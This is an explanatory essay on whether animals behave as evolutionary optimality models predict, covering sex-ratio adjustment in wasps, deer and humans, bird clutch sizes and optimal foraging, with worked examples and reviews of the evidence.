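Averages across broods can't show how closely individual mothers match the predicted sex ratio, especially when two mothers share a fig. Greeff and Newman (2010), in *Testing models of facultative sex ratio adjustment in the pollinating fig wasp*, therefore genotyped 2,489 wasps from 28 figs, each with two mothers, and assigned the offspring to their mothers. They compared a model in which a mother responds only to the size of her own clutch with one in which she responds to the sizes of both clutches. The data were 36 times more likely under the second model.

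Even so, mothers had on average 1.3 fewer sons than the model predicted. Greeff and Newman then calculated a selection coefficient, here the fraction of fitness that a mother loses compared with the best she could have done against her actual rival. The median was 0.010 and the mean was 0.021. Part of this loss was due to chance, because simulated mothers who aimed at exactly the right ratio, but whose eggs each became male or female at random, lost 0.012 on average.

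The simulation also showed that a stricter test would have rejected the model even if the wasps had followed it perfectly. Steven Orzack had suggested accepting an optimality model only if its predictions correlated with the observations at a high value such as 0.95. The correlation averaged only 0.387 for simulated mothers, which followed the model perfectly, and was 0.397 for real wasps.

A 1% loss of fitness is small compared with the gains from having mostly daughters. The fitness curve is very flat near the optimum. In an example from Greeff and Kjellberg, a mother who lays 210 eggs in a two-mother fig does best with 45 sons, but having between 42 and 48 sons still gives her at least 99.9% of the maximum fitness.

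Selection can still act on errors this small. By the arithmetic used earlier for types A and B, a 1% advantage would take a heritable type from 1% to 99% of a population in about 920 generations. If conditions stayed the same, selection should have removed a consistent bias of this size. Its persistence suggests that conditions vary too much for any fixed rule to be best, or that the model leaves something out. The estimate is also somewhat circular, because Greeff and Newman had to use the theory's own fitness equation to calculate how much the errors reduce fitness.

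### The wasps that ignored the formula

Hamilton's theory failed much worse for *Melittobia*, a genus of parasitic wasps. It should apply to them because sons mate where they hatch. But *Cooperative interactions among females can lead to even more extraordinary sex ratios* reports that females of several *Melittobia* species have about 2% sons when laying alone and hardly change this when others join them. The formula predicts 38% sons when five mothers lay together.

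Researchers tried several explanations. *Individual sex ratios and offspring emergence patterns in a parasitoid wasp* considered whether lethal fights among adult sons might reduce the value of having more of them. Heavy inbreeding was another possible explanation. *Development of microsatellite markers and estimation of inbreeding frequency* (Abe and Pannebakker, 2017) estimated that 87% of matings in one Japanese population and more than 99% in another were between siblings. But even if every female mated with a brother, the formula would still predict 27% sons for five mothers. The female bias seemed even harder to explain after *Inexplicably female biased sex ratios in Melittobia wasps* found that females who had 10% or 20% sons had higher fitness than females with the usual ratio.

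The likely answer came from studying the wasps outdoors. *A solution to a sex ratio puzzle in Melittobia wasps* (Abe, Iritani and colleagues, 2021) found that the sex ratio depends on whether a mother has left the patch where she emerged. Mothers who stay lay their eggs alongside close relatives, and about 2% of their offspring are sons, according to Kanagawa University (2021). Mothers who disperse lay alongside unrelated females, and they have more sons when more mothers share the patch, as Hamilton predicted.

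Relatedness matters because an extra son takes matings from the other mothers' sons. His mother loses nothing by this if the other mothers are unrelated to her, but if they are her sisters, their sons are her nephews and share many of her genes. At the extreme, a group of genetically identical mothers should behave like a single mother and together produce just enough sons to mate with all their daughters.

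Laboratory wasps never disperse, so for decades researchers tested females under conditions that in nature would mean their neighbours were relatives. JST, Japan's science and technology agency, reports that laboratory females had similar proportions of sons whether they laid with sisters or with unrelated wasps. Females seem to respond to whether they have dispersed, which is usually a good guide to relatedness in nature but not in the laboratory.

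Researchers proposed this explanation after the original prediction had failed, so it calls for some caution. It has better support than most explanations devised to save a theory, because the researchers checked the mothers' relatedness with DNA and because the dispersing females do adjust to n. But someone who had used Hamilton's formula in 1967 to predict the sex ratio of *Melittobia* in a laboratory would have been wrong by a factor of nearly twenty, and could not have foreseen the error from the formula.

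Relatedness may not fully explain the sex ratios of another group, *Sclerodermus*, whose females often share a host. *Mutually beneficial host exploitation and ultra-biased sex ratios in quasisocial parasitoids* reports an average of 3.2% sons across 110 broods of one species. Each mother contributed about 0.8 sons, however many other mothers were present. Including relatedness in the existing models brings the prediction closer to the observed ratio but still leaves a large gap. Theorists have since asked whether cooperation between females could favour such extreme ratios, and *Individual- and group-level sex ratios under local mate competition* examines whether dominant mothers kill the offspring of others.

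## Do mothers in good condition have more sons?

By Fisher's argument, sons and daughters are worth the same to the average parent in a balanced population. Trivers and Willard (1973), in *Natural Selection of Parental Ability to Vary the Sex Ratio of Offspring*, argued that they may not be worth the same to a particular mother. A strong mother should have sons and a weak one daughters, provided that:

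1. mothers in better condition raise young that are in better condition when parental care ends;
2. those differences last into adulthood; and
3. condition affects males' breeding success more than females'.

Their example was caribou. A bull in good condition can keep other males away and father many calves, while a cow in good condition has only somewhat more calves than a weak one. So a strong cow gets more grandchildren from a son, and a weak cow gets more from a daughter.

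### Where the best sex switches

The made-up figures below describe a population in which every mother has equal numbers of sons and daughters. Each extra point of a mother's condition adds two grandchildren through a son but only one through a daughter.

| Mother's condition | Grandchildren per son | Grandchildren per daughter | Better sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | Daughter |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | Daughter |
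| 3 | 6 | 6 | Either |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | Son |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | Son |

If a son is worth λc to a mother in condition c, and a daughter is worth c + k, the two lines cross at c = k/(λ − 1). Here λ = 2 and k = 3, so they cross at c = 3. In *The Trivers–Willard hypothesis*, Veller, Haig and Nowak (2016) treat straight lines like these as the classic case and show that the prediction about sex ratios holds for many other curves.

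The crossing point moves once other mothers adjust. If only strong mothers have sons, every son faces strong rivals, and the values in the "son" column fall. Suppose there are equal numbers of mothers at each level and all have the same number of young. The crossing point then moves up to level 4, and about 39% of the young are male, rather than the 50% that Trivers and Willard expected because they thought the mothers' biases would cancel out.

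Trivers and Willard also expected parents in good condition to favour sons in the care they give after birth, but Veller and colleagues show that this doesn't follow. In the table, better condition always adds more to a son's success than to a daughter's, so a mother with a son and a daughter should give more to the son even if she is in poor condition. The evidence for biased care is also poorer. Of eight studies of non-human mammals that Veller and colleagues cite, four found the predicted bias.

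### The red deer of Rum

The best-known evidence comes from the Scottish island of Rum, where red deer stags fight over groups of females (hinds). Tim Clutton-Brock and colleagues reported in 1984 that dominant hinds bore a higher proportion of sons than subordinate hinds did. *Great expectations*, published two years later, compared how successful the calves became. Sons did better than daughters if their mothers ranked above the median, while daughters did better if their mothers were subordinate. Few studies of wild mammals can show this reversal, because it takes lifetime records of both mothers and offspring.

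The premise that condition matters more to males has mixed support on Rum. *Early determinants of lifetime reproductive success* reports that males with a higher birth weight had more offspring over their lives, while birth weight made no difference to females. But a cold spring or a high population density in the year of birth reduced several components of females' fitness and didn't affect males' breeding success. So which sex is more sensitive depends on what "condition" means. The measure also matters for mothers, since Cotner and Wassenberg (2020), in *Testing Trivers-Willard in red deer*, note that a hind's social rank predicts the sex of her calves but her bodily condition doesn't.

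In 1999 Loeske Kruuk and colleagues reported that the link between a hind's rank and having sons had faded as the island's deer population grew. The share of males among all calves also fell in years with more deer or wetter winters, when hinds were short of food. *Relationships between sex ratio, climate and density in red deer* (Mysterud, Yoccoz and colleagues, 2000) contrasts this with Hordaland in Norway, where another team found that the share of males rose with the number of hinds.

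Trivers and Willard would predict fewer sons in hungry years, but the reason may simply be that male foetuses are more fragile. More males than females die in the womb in deer, cattle and humans. A common explanation is that males have only one X chromosome, so they have no second copy to make up for a harmful gene on it. Trivers and Willard replied that this couldn't explain why the mother's condition affects the losses, and they interpreted the deaths as part of how mothers adjust the sex ratio. Their reply isn't decisive, since a fragile foetus would presumably suffer more in a starving mother.

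### Results across mammals

Sheldon and West (2004), in *Maternal dominance, maternal condition, and offspring sex ratio in ungulate mammals*, pooled 37 studies of 18 species of hoofed mammals. The average correlation between a mother's condition and her proportion of sons was 0.09. If half the mothers in a herd were strong and half were weak, a correlation of that size would mean 54.5% sons for the strong mothers and 45.5% for the weak ones. Veller and colleagues counted 29 studies in which mothers in better condition had a higher proportion of sons, as predicted. Fifteen of the 37 studies had statistically significant results, and 13 of those agreed with the prediction.

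The correlation was stronger in species whose males are much larger than their females. This supports the theory, because Trivers and Willard predicted in 1973 that sex ratios would vary most with mothers' condition in species where males differ most in breeding success, and large males are a rough sign of intense competition for mates.

*Facultative adjustment of mammalian sex ratios in support of the Trivers-Willard hypothesis* (Cameron, 2004) reviewed studies across mammals. According to Discover's *The biology of sex ratios*, 34% of its 422 studies supported the hypothesis, 8.5% found the opposite, and most found no effect. If condition had no effect, about 2.5% of studies would reach significance in each direction by chance, and both percentages are well above that. Either mothers in good condition do have more daughters in some populations, which would explain the contrary results,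 or journals are more likely to publish a striking result whichever direction it points.

There is also some evidence that parents can benefit from having a biased mix of sons and daughters. According to Live Science, Joseph Garner and colleagues used more than 90 years of records from San Diego Zoo, covering 198 mammal species, and found that animals with such a mix had more grandchildren. *Do mothers prefer helpers or smaller litters?* counts this as clear evidence that biasing the sex ratio is adaptive in mammals. The finding doesn't show that mothers use their own condition to decide. *Variance in offspring sex ratio and maternal allocation*, a 2023 paper, still calls it unclear whether vertebrates adjust the sex of their young to increase their own fitness.

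### Humans

Trivers and Willard applied their argument to people by treating socioeconomic status as condition. If women tend to marry men of higher status than their own, a man at the top should have more children than his sister, and a woman at the bottom should have more than her brother. High-status parents should therefore have more sons. The biologist John Lazarus later reviewed 54 human studies. According to Discover, 26 supported the hypothesis, one found evidence against it and the rest found no effect. Veller and colleagues write that studies with enough data tend to find a small bias in the predicted direction.

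Researchers can count many things as condition. *Socioeconomic status and sex ratio in the contemporary Hungarian population* explains that Trivers and Willard meant bodily condition, such as weight, but that the hypothesis can cover any trait that parents pass on and that affects sons' and daughters' breeding success differently. Some measures can also be linked to the sex ratio through other causes. *Socioeconomic status influences sex ratios in a Chinese rural population* points out that parents may change the sex ratio through deliberate choices such as sex-selective abortion.

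The statistician Andrew Gelman has criticized this literature for using samples that are too small. For example, he criticized a claim that attractive parents have more daughters, which was based on the idea that beauty helps daughters more than sons. The human sex ratio is very stable, so any true effect is probably small. *Maternal stress and sex ratio at birth in Sweden* puts the ratio at about 51.2% boys in most populations. Suppose researchers compare 1,500 births to high-status mothers with 1,500 to low-status mothers, and the true difference is half a percentage point. The observed difference would have to reach about 3.6 points to be statistically significant, so every significant result would exaggerate the effect at least sevenfold. About one in five of those results would also be in the wrong direction.

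### Why the results are so uneven

A mammal's sex depends on which sperm reaches the egg, and *Do mothers prefer helpers or smaller litters?* suggests that chromosomal sex determination is probably one reason why effects on the sex ratio are smaller in vertebrates than in other animals. A mother could still influence which embryos survive. *Sex ratios at birth vary with environmental harshness but not maternal condition* describes evidence from cattle and mice that male embryos survive better when there is more glucose in the mother's blood, and female embryos when there is less. But the mechanism remains uncertain, because stress also raises glucose and yet seems to reduce the number of sons. Silk and Strum (2010), in *Maternal Condition Does Not Influence Birth Sex Ratios in Anubis Baboons*, note that the studies of rodents and hoofed mammals in Cameron's review consistently supported the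 prediction when researchers measured condition at conception, while those of marsupials, seals and primates were less consistent. Sex chromosomes can't explain this difference, since all of these animals have them.

Some of the differences arise because the premises don't hold in every species. In many monkeys, daughters stay in the group and inherit their mother's rank, while sons leave. A high-ranking mother may then gain more from a daughter, although *Do mothers prefer helpers or smaller litters?* reports mixed support for this version too. Male roe deer vary less in breeding success than male red deer, and Hewison, Gaillard and colleagues found in *Big mothers invest more in daughters* that larger roe deer mothers put more into daughters. *Reformulation of Trivers–Willard hypothesis for parental investment*, a 2022 modelling paper, finds that which sex is the better investment depends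 on how steeply each sex's success rises with investment, not on how much success varies, so showing that males vary more than females isn't enough to predict that mothers in good condition will favour sons.

The reasoning from the three premises is sound, but it predicts little until someone has checked the premises in the species being studied. A biologist who knows only that a mother is in good condition can't say whether she should have more sons or more daughters.

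Another explanation is that many studies measured condition poorly or too late. A mother's weight after birth may reflect how much the pregnancy depleted her rather than the resources she had beforehand. Both large reviews found clearer effects when researchers measured condition by the time of conception. Of the 25 studies in Cameron's review that measured it directly at conception, 22 found that mothers in good condition had more sons. In Sheldon and West's review, the correlation was 0.17 to 0.25 for measures taken before conception or based on dominance, but only 0.05 to 0.06 for bodily measures taken after conception.

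However, the reviews disagree about what to measure. Cameron favoured bodily condition, arguing that rank is only a stand-in for it. Sheldon and West found stronger effects for rank, perhaps because rank better predicts how much food a mother will be able to get later. Silk and Strum tested both measures in wild baboons in Kenya. Four times a month, observers scored each female for visible ribs and pelvis and other signs of poor condition. Across 202 infants of known sex, neither the mother's condition at conception nor her rank had a significant effect on the infant's sex. Baboons seem to fit the premises, since males are much larger than females and compete for mates, although rank also passes from mother to daughter. But 202 births are too few to rule out an effect as small as the average in hoofed mammals.

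Most samples are too small to detect the effects researchers are looking for. *Evidence for a male‐biased sex ratio in the offspring* cites advice to use at least 50 young when studying sex ratios in mammals. With 50, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, and reliably detecting a correlation of 0.09 would take nearly 1,000 births. The same paper warns that interest in skewed ratios may have biased what gets published. This seems to have happened with the primate data. Silk and Strum report that in two meta-analyses the difference in offspring sex ratio between high-ranking and low-ranking mothers shrank as samples grew, which suggests that much of it was chance. Selective publication is a less convincing explanation for the hoofed mammal data, because it wouldn't obviously make the correlation stronger in species with larger males.

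### Small hosts and large hosts

The same argument works much better for parasitic wasps whose young each develop on a single host insect. The host is the larva's whole food supply, so a mother can judge how much food her offspring will get before she lays the egg, and choose its sex accordingly. A deer, by contrast, has to commit to her offspring's sex months before she knows how much milk she will produce.

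*Frequency‐dependent two‐sex models* reports that these wasps lay mostly sons on small hosts and mostly daughters on large ones. This is the reverse of the pattern in caribou, because female wasp larvae gain more from extra food than males do.

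## Why do birds lay fewer eggs than they could raise?

Biologists have also tried to predict how many young a parent should have at once. In the 1940s, many of them believed that birds limited their clutches (the eggs laid for one brood) so that the population wouldn't exhaust its food. The British ornithologist David Lack argued that selection acts on individual parents instead. In 1947 he proposed that the most common clutch size in a population is the one that yields the most surviving young, because parents with larger clutches can't feed all their chicks properly and those with smaller clutches could have fed more.

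Lack's hypothesis treats each brood separately. *Clutch Size* (Godfray, Partridge and Harvey, 1991) explains that the hypothesis applies only when raising the most young from one clutch also means raising the most over a lifetime. That is true of an animal that breeds once, but most birds can breed again the following year.

### The best clutch, with and without a cost

Suppose each chick in a brood of n survives with probability 1 − 0.08n, because larger broods leave less food for each chick. The expected number of survivors is then n(1 − 0.08n).

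| Eggs (n) | Chance that each chick survives | Surviving young | Surviving young minus 0.3 per egg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.76 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 2.72 | 1.52 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 3.12 | 1.32 |
| 7 | 0.44 | 3.08 | 0.98 |

Lack's hypothesis predicts six eggs. Suppose that rearing a brood wears the parent out, so that each egg reduces its future offspring by 0.3. The quantity to maximize becomes n(1 − 0.08n) − 0.3n, and the best clutch falls to four. Biologists call this loss a cost of reproduction. A typical clutch of four in this population would contradict Lack's original hypothesis but match the version that includes the loss.

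### Adding and removing chicks

The great tit, a small songbird, nests readily in boxes, and researchers have monitored the population in Wytham Wood near Oxford since 1947. In 1987 Mark Boyce and Christopher Perrins reported that the average clutch there was about 8.5 eggs, but that clutches of 12 produced the most surviving young. By Lack's hypothesis, the typical Wytham great tit was laying three or four eggs too few.

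Experimenters can test the hypothesis more directly by moving newly hatched chicks between nests. Vander Werf (1992), in *Lack's Clutch Size Hypothesis*, pooled 42 studies in which researchers enlarged broods. The enlarged broods produced an average of 0.55 standard deviations more fledglings (young that leave the nest) than normal ones. Parents could therefore raise more young than they had laid eggs for.

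The number of fledglings can be a poor measure of reproductive success, because underfed ones may die in their first winter. Pettifor and colleagues (2001), in *The individual optimization of fitness*, followed 1,392 great tit nests over ten years and changed the brood size in 575. Nests with at least two extra young fledged 10.96 on average, compared with 8.68 for controls, but the extra young made the chicks lighter on average. When the researchers counted recruits (young that survived to join the breeding population), the brood size that produced the most was only 0.42 chicks larger than the parents' own clutch, a difference that was not statistically significant.

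Even within one species, the answer depends on the population. Tinbergen and Sanz (2004), in *Strong evidence for selection for larger brood size*, changed brood sizes in a recently established population of great tits in the northern Netherlands. Enlarged broods gave the highest fitness, and raising them did not reduce the parents' survival. Perhaps the population had not had time to adjust to local conditions. Godfray and colleagues concluded that in most experiments across bird species, the usual clutch was the same size as the most productive one or slightly smaller.

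### Differences between parents

Part of the gap at Wytham may come from comparing different birds. Suppose a population has weak, average and strong parents, and that each chick in the brood lowers every chick's chance of survival by 1/8, 1/12 or 1/16 respectively. The best clutches are then four, six and eight eggs, which give two, three and four survivors. If every bird lays its own best clutch, eight-egg nests will be the most productive, and a biologist may conclude that the other birds are laying too few, even though a weak parent with eight chicks would lose them all.

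This objection applies to Boyce and Perrins's figures of 8.5 and 12 because they come from birds that chose their own clutch sizes. Two years later, Perrins and McCleery (1989) made a similar point in *Laying Dates and Clutch Size in the Great Tit*. They calculated that each day's delay in laying reduced the number of recruits by an average of 3.7%. Great tits usually lay one egg a day, so a bird with nine eggs that lays a tenth has 11% more eggs but loses about 4% of its recruits through the delay. By that reckoning, nearly every bird should have kept laying. Perrins and McCleery argued that a bird that stops at nine would not do as well with ten as the birds that normally lay ten.

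Pettifor and colleagues tested this by comparing parents that raised broods of the same size but had originally laid different numbers of eggs. Parents that had laid more eggs and had chicks removed produced more recruits than control parents. Parents that had laid fewer eggs and received extra chicks produced the fewest. This is good evidence that birds with larger clutches are better parents or have better territories.

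It is unclear whether each bird lays exactly its own best number. Godfray and colleagues describe two groups that analyzed the same great tit data with different statistical methods and reached opposite conclusions. Differences between parents can't explain why birds in the Dutch population did better with broods larger than their own.

### Lower survival

The standard explanation for why birds lay fewer eggs than they themselves could raise is that raising extra chicks lowers the parents' chance of surviving to breed again. Comparing birds that lay different numbers of eggs can hide this effect, because strong parents may both lay more eggs and live longer. Researchers therefore look for it by changing brood sizes.

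*No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival* (Winder, Simons and Burke, 2025) pooled 58 experimental and 20 observational estimates from 30 bird species. In the experiments, each added chick reduced the parent's odds of surviving to the next year by about 5%, with a confidence interval from a 13% reduction to a 4% increase. The effect was clearer with added chicks measured as a proportion of the species' usual clutch, where doubling a brood cut the odds by about 24%. Birds that naturally laid larger clutches survived better, as the argument about parental quality predicts.

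They then calculated how an average survival penalty of 5% per chick would affect the number of offspring a bird produces in its lifetime. Birds that raised larger broods every year generally still produced more. With a penalty of 14%, close to the limit of the confidence interval, they produced fewer in almost all cases. They concluded that the survival penalty exists but is too weak to explain the clutch sizes seen within species.

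Their calculation gives every extra chick full value, although chicks in larger broods often survive less well. The worked example can include both this effect and the parent's reduced survival. Suppose a bird lays the same number of eggs every year and has an even chance of surviving the year if it rears four chicks. If each further chick cuts the parent's odds of survival by 5%, six eggs is still the best clutch over its lifetime. If each cuts them by 14%, the best clutch is five. For four to be best, each would have to cut them by about 19%, which is well outside the range that Winder and colleagues estimated for the average species.

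McKinnon, Lagisz and colleagues (2026), in *Trade‐offs in avian parental care*, however, cite the same meta-analysis as strong support for a survival cost. The two readings are compatible, because a cost can exist without being large enough to matter. An earlier meta-analysis by Santos and Nakagawa, which McKinnon and colleagues also describe, found that males with enlarged broods had about 25% lower survival while females were unaffected. Winder and colleagues had more data and found no difference between the sexes.

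### Fewer young later

A parent that survives raising a large brood may still breed less well afterwards. Lars Gustafsson and William Sutherland (1988) added chicks to some collared flycatcher nests on the Swedish island of Gotland and removed chicks from others. Parents that had reared extra chicks laid fewer eggs in later years. *Adaptive Density Dependence of Avian Clutch Size* (Both, Tinbergen and Visser, 2000) lists this experiment among the studies in which parents with their natural brood size had higher fitness than those with either more or fewer chicks.

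Raising a larger brood can also reduce breeding later in the same summer, because some great tits raise a second brood. In *Effect of experimentally altered brood size*, Smith, Källander and Nilsson changed the size of first broods when the chicks were five days old, and found that this affected how often and how soon parents laid a second clutch. Both and colleagues found that Dutch great tits were less likely to raise a second brood after rearing a larger first one. But earlier work on the same population had found that brood size had no effect on the parents' fecundity in later years, so the flycatcher result doesn't hold for all small songbirds.

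### Bad years

Boyce and Perrins had a different explanation for the Wytham data, which was that large clutches do well in most years but very badly in some. A type of bird multiplies from one generation to the next, so its long-term growth depends on the geometric mean of its yearly growth factors:

G = (w₁ × w₂ × … × w_T)^(1/T),

where w₁ is the factor by which the type multiplies in the first year, and so on for T years.

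Suppose good and bad years alternate. A type that lays large clutches multiplies by 2 in good years and by 0.4 in bad ones, while a type that lays small clutches multiplies by 1.3 and 0.9. The large-clutch type has the higher arithmetic mean, 1.2 against 1.1, but the lower geometric mean, 0.89 against 1.08. If both start with 100 birds, after ten years there will be about 33 of the large-clutch type and 219 of the small-clutch type. A single year with no survivors or offspring would wipe out either type, however well it did in other years.

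This applies only when bad conditions hit the whole population at once. If some nests fail every year while others thrive, the type's yearly growth is the ordinary average across nests, and this variation does not itself favour small clutches.

Godfray and colleagues accept that Boyce and Perrins's calculation can account for the difference between the average and the most productive clutch at Wytham, but they question its measure of fitness, because great tits can live for several years and birds of different ages breed in the same year. A parent that loses its whole brood in a bad year may survive to breed in a good one, so the example above, in which each generation lasts one year, exaggerates the danger of bad years.

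The explanation also implies that broods with extra chicks should produce more recruits in good years. Pettifor and colleagues found no year in which enlarged broods produced significantly more recruits than control broods. This result is evidence against the explanation, although each year's sample of nests may have been too small to detect a modest gain.

### When is it legitimate to add a cost?

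Nobody measured the cost of 0.3 offspring per egg in the worked example. The best clutch is six eggs if the cost is below 0.12, five if it is between 0.12 and 0.28, and four if it is between 0.28 and 0.44. It keeps shrinking as the cost rises, down to a single egg at 0.76 or more. So for any clutch of one to six eggs, a modeller can find a cost that makes it optimal, and only a clutch of seven or more would count against the model. Critics have this kind of freedom in mind when they charge that adaptationists can always find another story.

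A model can legitimately include an extra drawback of large clutches if someone measures it independently of the clutch size it is supposed to explain. Brood experiments do this, and the reduction in survival they measured was too small to explain clutch size in the average species. But the experiments may miss part of the effect, because experimenters usually add chicks that have already hatched, so the parents don't have to produce or incubate the extra eggs. Both and colleagues cite experiments in which parents did better with donated chicks than when they had to lay and incubate the eggs.

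The other way to justify an assumed drawback of raising more chicks is to show that it correctly predicts something else. If parents limit their effort to protect their future breeding, species with high adult survival have more future breeding to protect and should respond less to extra chicks. McKinnon and colleagues tested this with 62 experiments on 31 species. Parents generally fed enlarged broods more and reduced broods less, but a species' adult survival explained almost none of the variation in how strongly they responded. One weakness of the test is that the longest-lived species in the data lay only one or two eggs, so adding a single chick can double the brood.

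A more successful prediction concerns parasitic wasps. In some species the mother injects a single egg into her host, and the egg divides into up to several thousand identical larvae. Because she uses only one egg however many young it produces, a larger brood doesn't reduce her future breeding, so the brood should reach the most productive size. Godfray and colleagues report that these wasps have the largest broods of any such parasites.

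A study by Both and colleagues shows how hard it is to justify a fitness cost even with good data. Great tits lay fewer eggs in years when more pairs breed nearby. Using brood experiments from 1983 to 1990, they built a model that counted recruits and surviving parents to predict how steeply clutch size should fall. The model predicted a drop of at least seven eggs for each additional pair per hectare, but the observed drop was about three.

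Before adding anything to the model, they checked whether the birds were making a mistake. If so, larger clutches should have been especially successful in uncrowded years and smaller ones in crowded years. They found no such pattern in unaltered nests and concluded that the model had left out a burden or constraint, most likely the burden of laying eggs. The check is imperfect because it compares birds that chose their own clutch sizes. The burden of laying could also explain why birds laid fewer eggs than predicted in uncrowded years, but not why they laid more than predicted in crowded ones.

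## Do animals forage at the best possible rate?

Clutch-size models had problems partly because raising a brood affects a parent for years afterwards, and those effects are hard to measure. Feeding is easier to study because an experimenter can control how often an animal encounters food and measure how long it takes to eat each item.

Biologists call their models of feeding optimal foraging theory. Most of these models assume that animals maximize the energy they gain per unit of time. Goss-Custard, Whitt and colleagues (2026) explain this assumption in *Foraging by Common Redshanks Tringa totanus on the Polychaete Worms Hediste diversicolor* by saying that an animal that gets its food quickly has more time for other things that affect its fitness, such as rearing young or watching for predators.

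### Which food to eat

Suppose a bird meets two kinds of prey, one item at a time. Prey A gives 10 units of energy and takes 2 seconds to handle, which includes catching and swallowing it. The bird finds one after an average of 10 seconds of searching. If it eats only prey A, it gains 10 units every 12 seconds on average, or about 0.83 units per second.

Prey B gives 3 units and takes 4 seconds to handle. Eating one brings in 0.75 units per second, which is less than the bird gets by ignoring it and looking for another A. If A becomes half as common, the bird needs 22 seconds to find and eat one, and its rate falls to 0.45 units per second. It should then eat every B it meets.

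To put this generally, let E be the energy in an item, h its handling time, and λ the number the bird meets per second of searching. The rate from eating only A is

R = λ_A E_A / (1 + λ_A h_A),

and the rate from eating both is

(λ_A E_A + λ_B E_B) / (1 + λ_A h_A + λ_B h_B).

The second rate is higher than R when λ_A E_A + λ_B E_B > R(1 + λ_A h_A) + Rλ_B h_B. By the definition of R, the first terms on each side are equal and cancel. Dividing what remains by λ_B h_B gives

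E_B / h_B > R.

Surprisingly, the condition does not depend on how abundant B is. If the bird in the first example met one B every second and ate them all, its rate would fall from 0.83 to 0.77, because it would spend most of its time handling poor food.

The model also predicts an all-or-nothing choice. With these numbers, the bird should eat every B if it meets fewer than about 0.088 A per second, and none if it meets more.

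### Great tits and sunfish

Krebs, Erichsen and colleagues tested these predictions in *Optimal prey selection in the Great Tit (Parus major)* (1977) by offering five captive great tits two kinds of mealworm prey on a moving belt, one more profitable than the other. When both kinds were rare, the birds took them without preference. When the profitable kind came more often, the birds ignored the poorer kind, however common it was. The model predicted that the birds would switch in a single step, but they didn't. The researchers suggested that the birds spent some time sampling the prey to find out what was available.

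Five birds are a small sample, and later work weakened the result. In an interview for Sridhar (2017), *Revisiting Krebs et al. 1977*, John Krebs said he had no reason to doubt the findings, but that other researchers had corrected the theory and that a repeat of the experiment had not reproduced all the results.

Berec, Krivan and Berec (2003) ran that repeat in *Are great tits (Parus major) really optimal foragers?*. They presented the prey in random order, so that a bird couldn't predict the next item, and tested four encounter rates. The birds ate the better prey in 95% of cases. When the better prey was rarer than the critical value, their consumption of the poorer prey was statistically indistinguishable from always attacking in 77% of cases. When the better prey was more common, they ate significantly less of the poorer prey than an always-attacking bird would in 67% of cases. No bird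 ever excluded the poorer prey completely. The great tits therefore became choosier in roughly the right conditions, but their consumption of the poorer prey stayed well above the predicted zero.

Werner and Hall (1974), in *Optimal Foraging and the Size Selection of Prey by the Bluegill Sunfish*, applied the same reasoning to fish eating water fleas. According to Macmillan's *Foraging Behavior*, they predicted that, given fleas of three sizes, the fish would take every one they met when all sizes were scarce and become choosier when large ones were abundant. Goss-Custard and colleagues describe the results as broadly in line with the theory.

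Fish can see large fleas from further away than small ones, so even a fish that attacked every flea it saw would eat more large ones than their share of the population. To avoid mistaking this effect for choice, Werner and Hall used feeding experiments to estimate how often the fish encountered each size.

A broad diet in the wild is weaker evidence, because an animal that never chose between prey would have one too. The ecologist John DeLong suggested in a 2021 book chapter that predators may mostly have broad diets because their prey is usually scarce, which agrees with the model.

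### Why the switch is gradual

The great tits' habit of taking some of the poorer prey is called a partial preference, and it is the most common way animals depart from the all-or-nothing rule. One possible reason is that an animal doesn't know exactly how abundant the better prey is.

Suppose the bird in the earlier example judges how common A is from its last minute of searching. It should switch at 0.088 A per second, or 5.3 per minute, so it eats B whenever it has met five or fewer A in that minute. If it meets A at random, chance will sometimes make A seem rarer or more common than it is.

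| A met per second of searching | Share of B that the model says to eat | Share of B that this bird eats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 2% |

The bird follows the rule exactly, given what it has seen, but its choices change gradually when averaged. *A mechanistic model for partial preferences* (2000) derives a similar curve by assuming that predators know the amount of prey only within the range of their senses.

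Partial preferences can also arise without mistakes. Krivan (2010) showed that they can be the best strategy once a model includes consumers' effect on their own food supply. If many animals eat only A, A becomes scarcer until B is worth eating too.

Partial preferences are hard to count for or against the theory because they have so many possible explanations. Pierce and Ollason (1987), in *Eight Reasons Why Optimal Foraging Theory Is a Complete Waste of Time*, listed several more, including errors in telling prey apart and runs of bad luck. They pointed out that without further tests nobody could tell which explanation was correct, or whether the animals were maximizing energy at all. Such tests are possible in principle. A bird that misjudges how common A is should make most of its mistakes near the switching point, as in the table, while a bird that can't tell A from B should make mistakes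 however common A is.

### When to leave a patch

Food often comes in patches, such as berry bushes, and a patch yields less and less as an animal feeds there. According to Eric Charnov's 1976 marginal value theorem, the animal should leave when its rate of gain in the patch has fallen to the average rate for the whole habitat, including travel time.

Suppose an animal finds 10√t items in its first t minutes in a patch, so it has 10 items after one minute but needs four minutes to reach 20.

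| Minutes in patch | Items found | Items per minute overall, 4-minute journey | Items per minute overall, 9-minute journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 20 | **2.50** | 1.54 |
| 9 | 30 | 2.31 | **1.67** |
| 16 | 40 | 2.00 | 1.60 |

If the next patch is four minutes away, the animal should stay for four minutes. By then it is finding 2.5 items per minute, which is also its overall average. If the next patch is nine minutes away, it should stay for nine.

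Biologists usually use a graph to find when the animal should leave the patch. They plot items found against time in the patch, which gives a curve that flattens out. They then mark a point on the time axis to the left of the curve's start, at a distance equal to the travel time. A straight line from this point to any point on the curve has a slope equal to the items found divided by the total time, including travel. The steepest such line is a tangent to the curve, and the animal should leave at the time where the two touch. A longer journey moves the starting point to the left, so the tangent touches the curve later.

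The theorem also predicts that animals will stay longer in richer patches, so that every patch they have used ends up with the same density of prey.

### Staying too long

In 1984 Alex Kacelnik published a field test on starlings collecting food for their chicks, which Nonacs (2001) summarizes in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*. Kacelnik gave the birds a single patch that delivered mealworms at a declining rate, and measured how long they stayed. The length of their visits varied widely, and they stayed longer than the marginal value theorem predicted more often than they left early. The currency (the quantity the birds are assumed to maximize) that best predicted their behaviour was the energy available for the chicks' growth. This makes biological sense for a parent, but a currency picked for its fit still needs testing on new data.

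The same pattern appears across species. Nonacs could compare predicted and observed times in 26 studies, and the times differed in 23. Animals mostly stayed too long in 19 of those studies and mostly left too early in two, while both errors were about equally common in the other two. In seven more studies, the results were incompatible with the prediction, but Nonacs couldn't determine the direction of the error.

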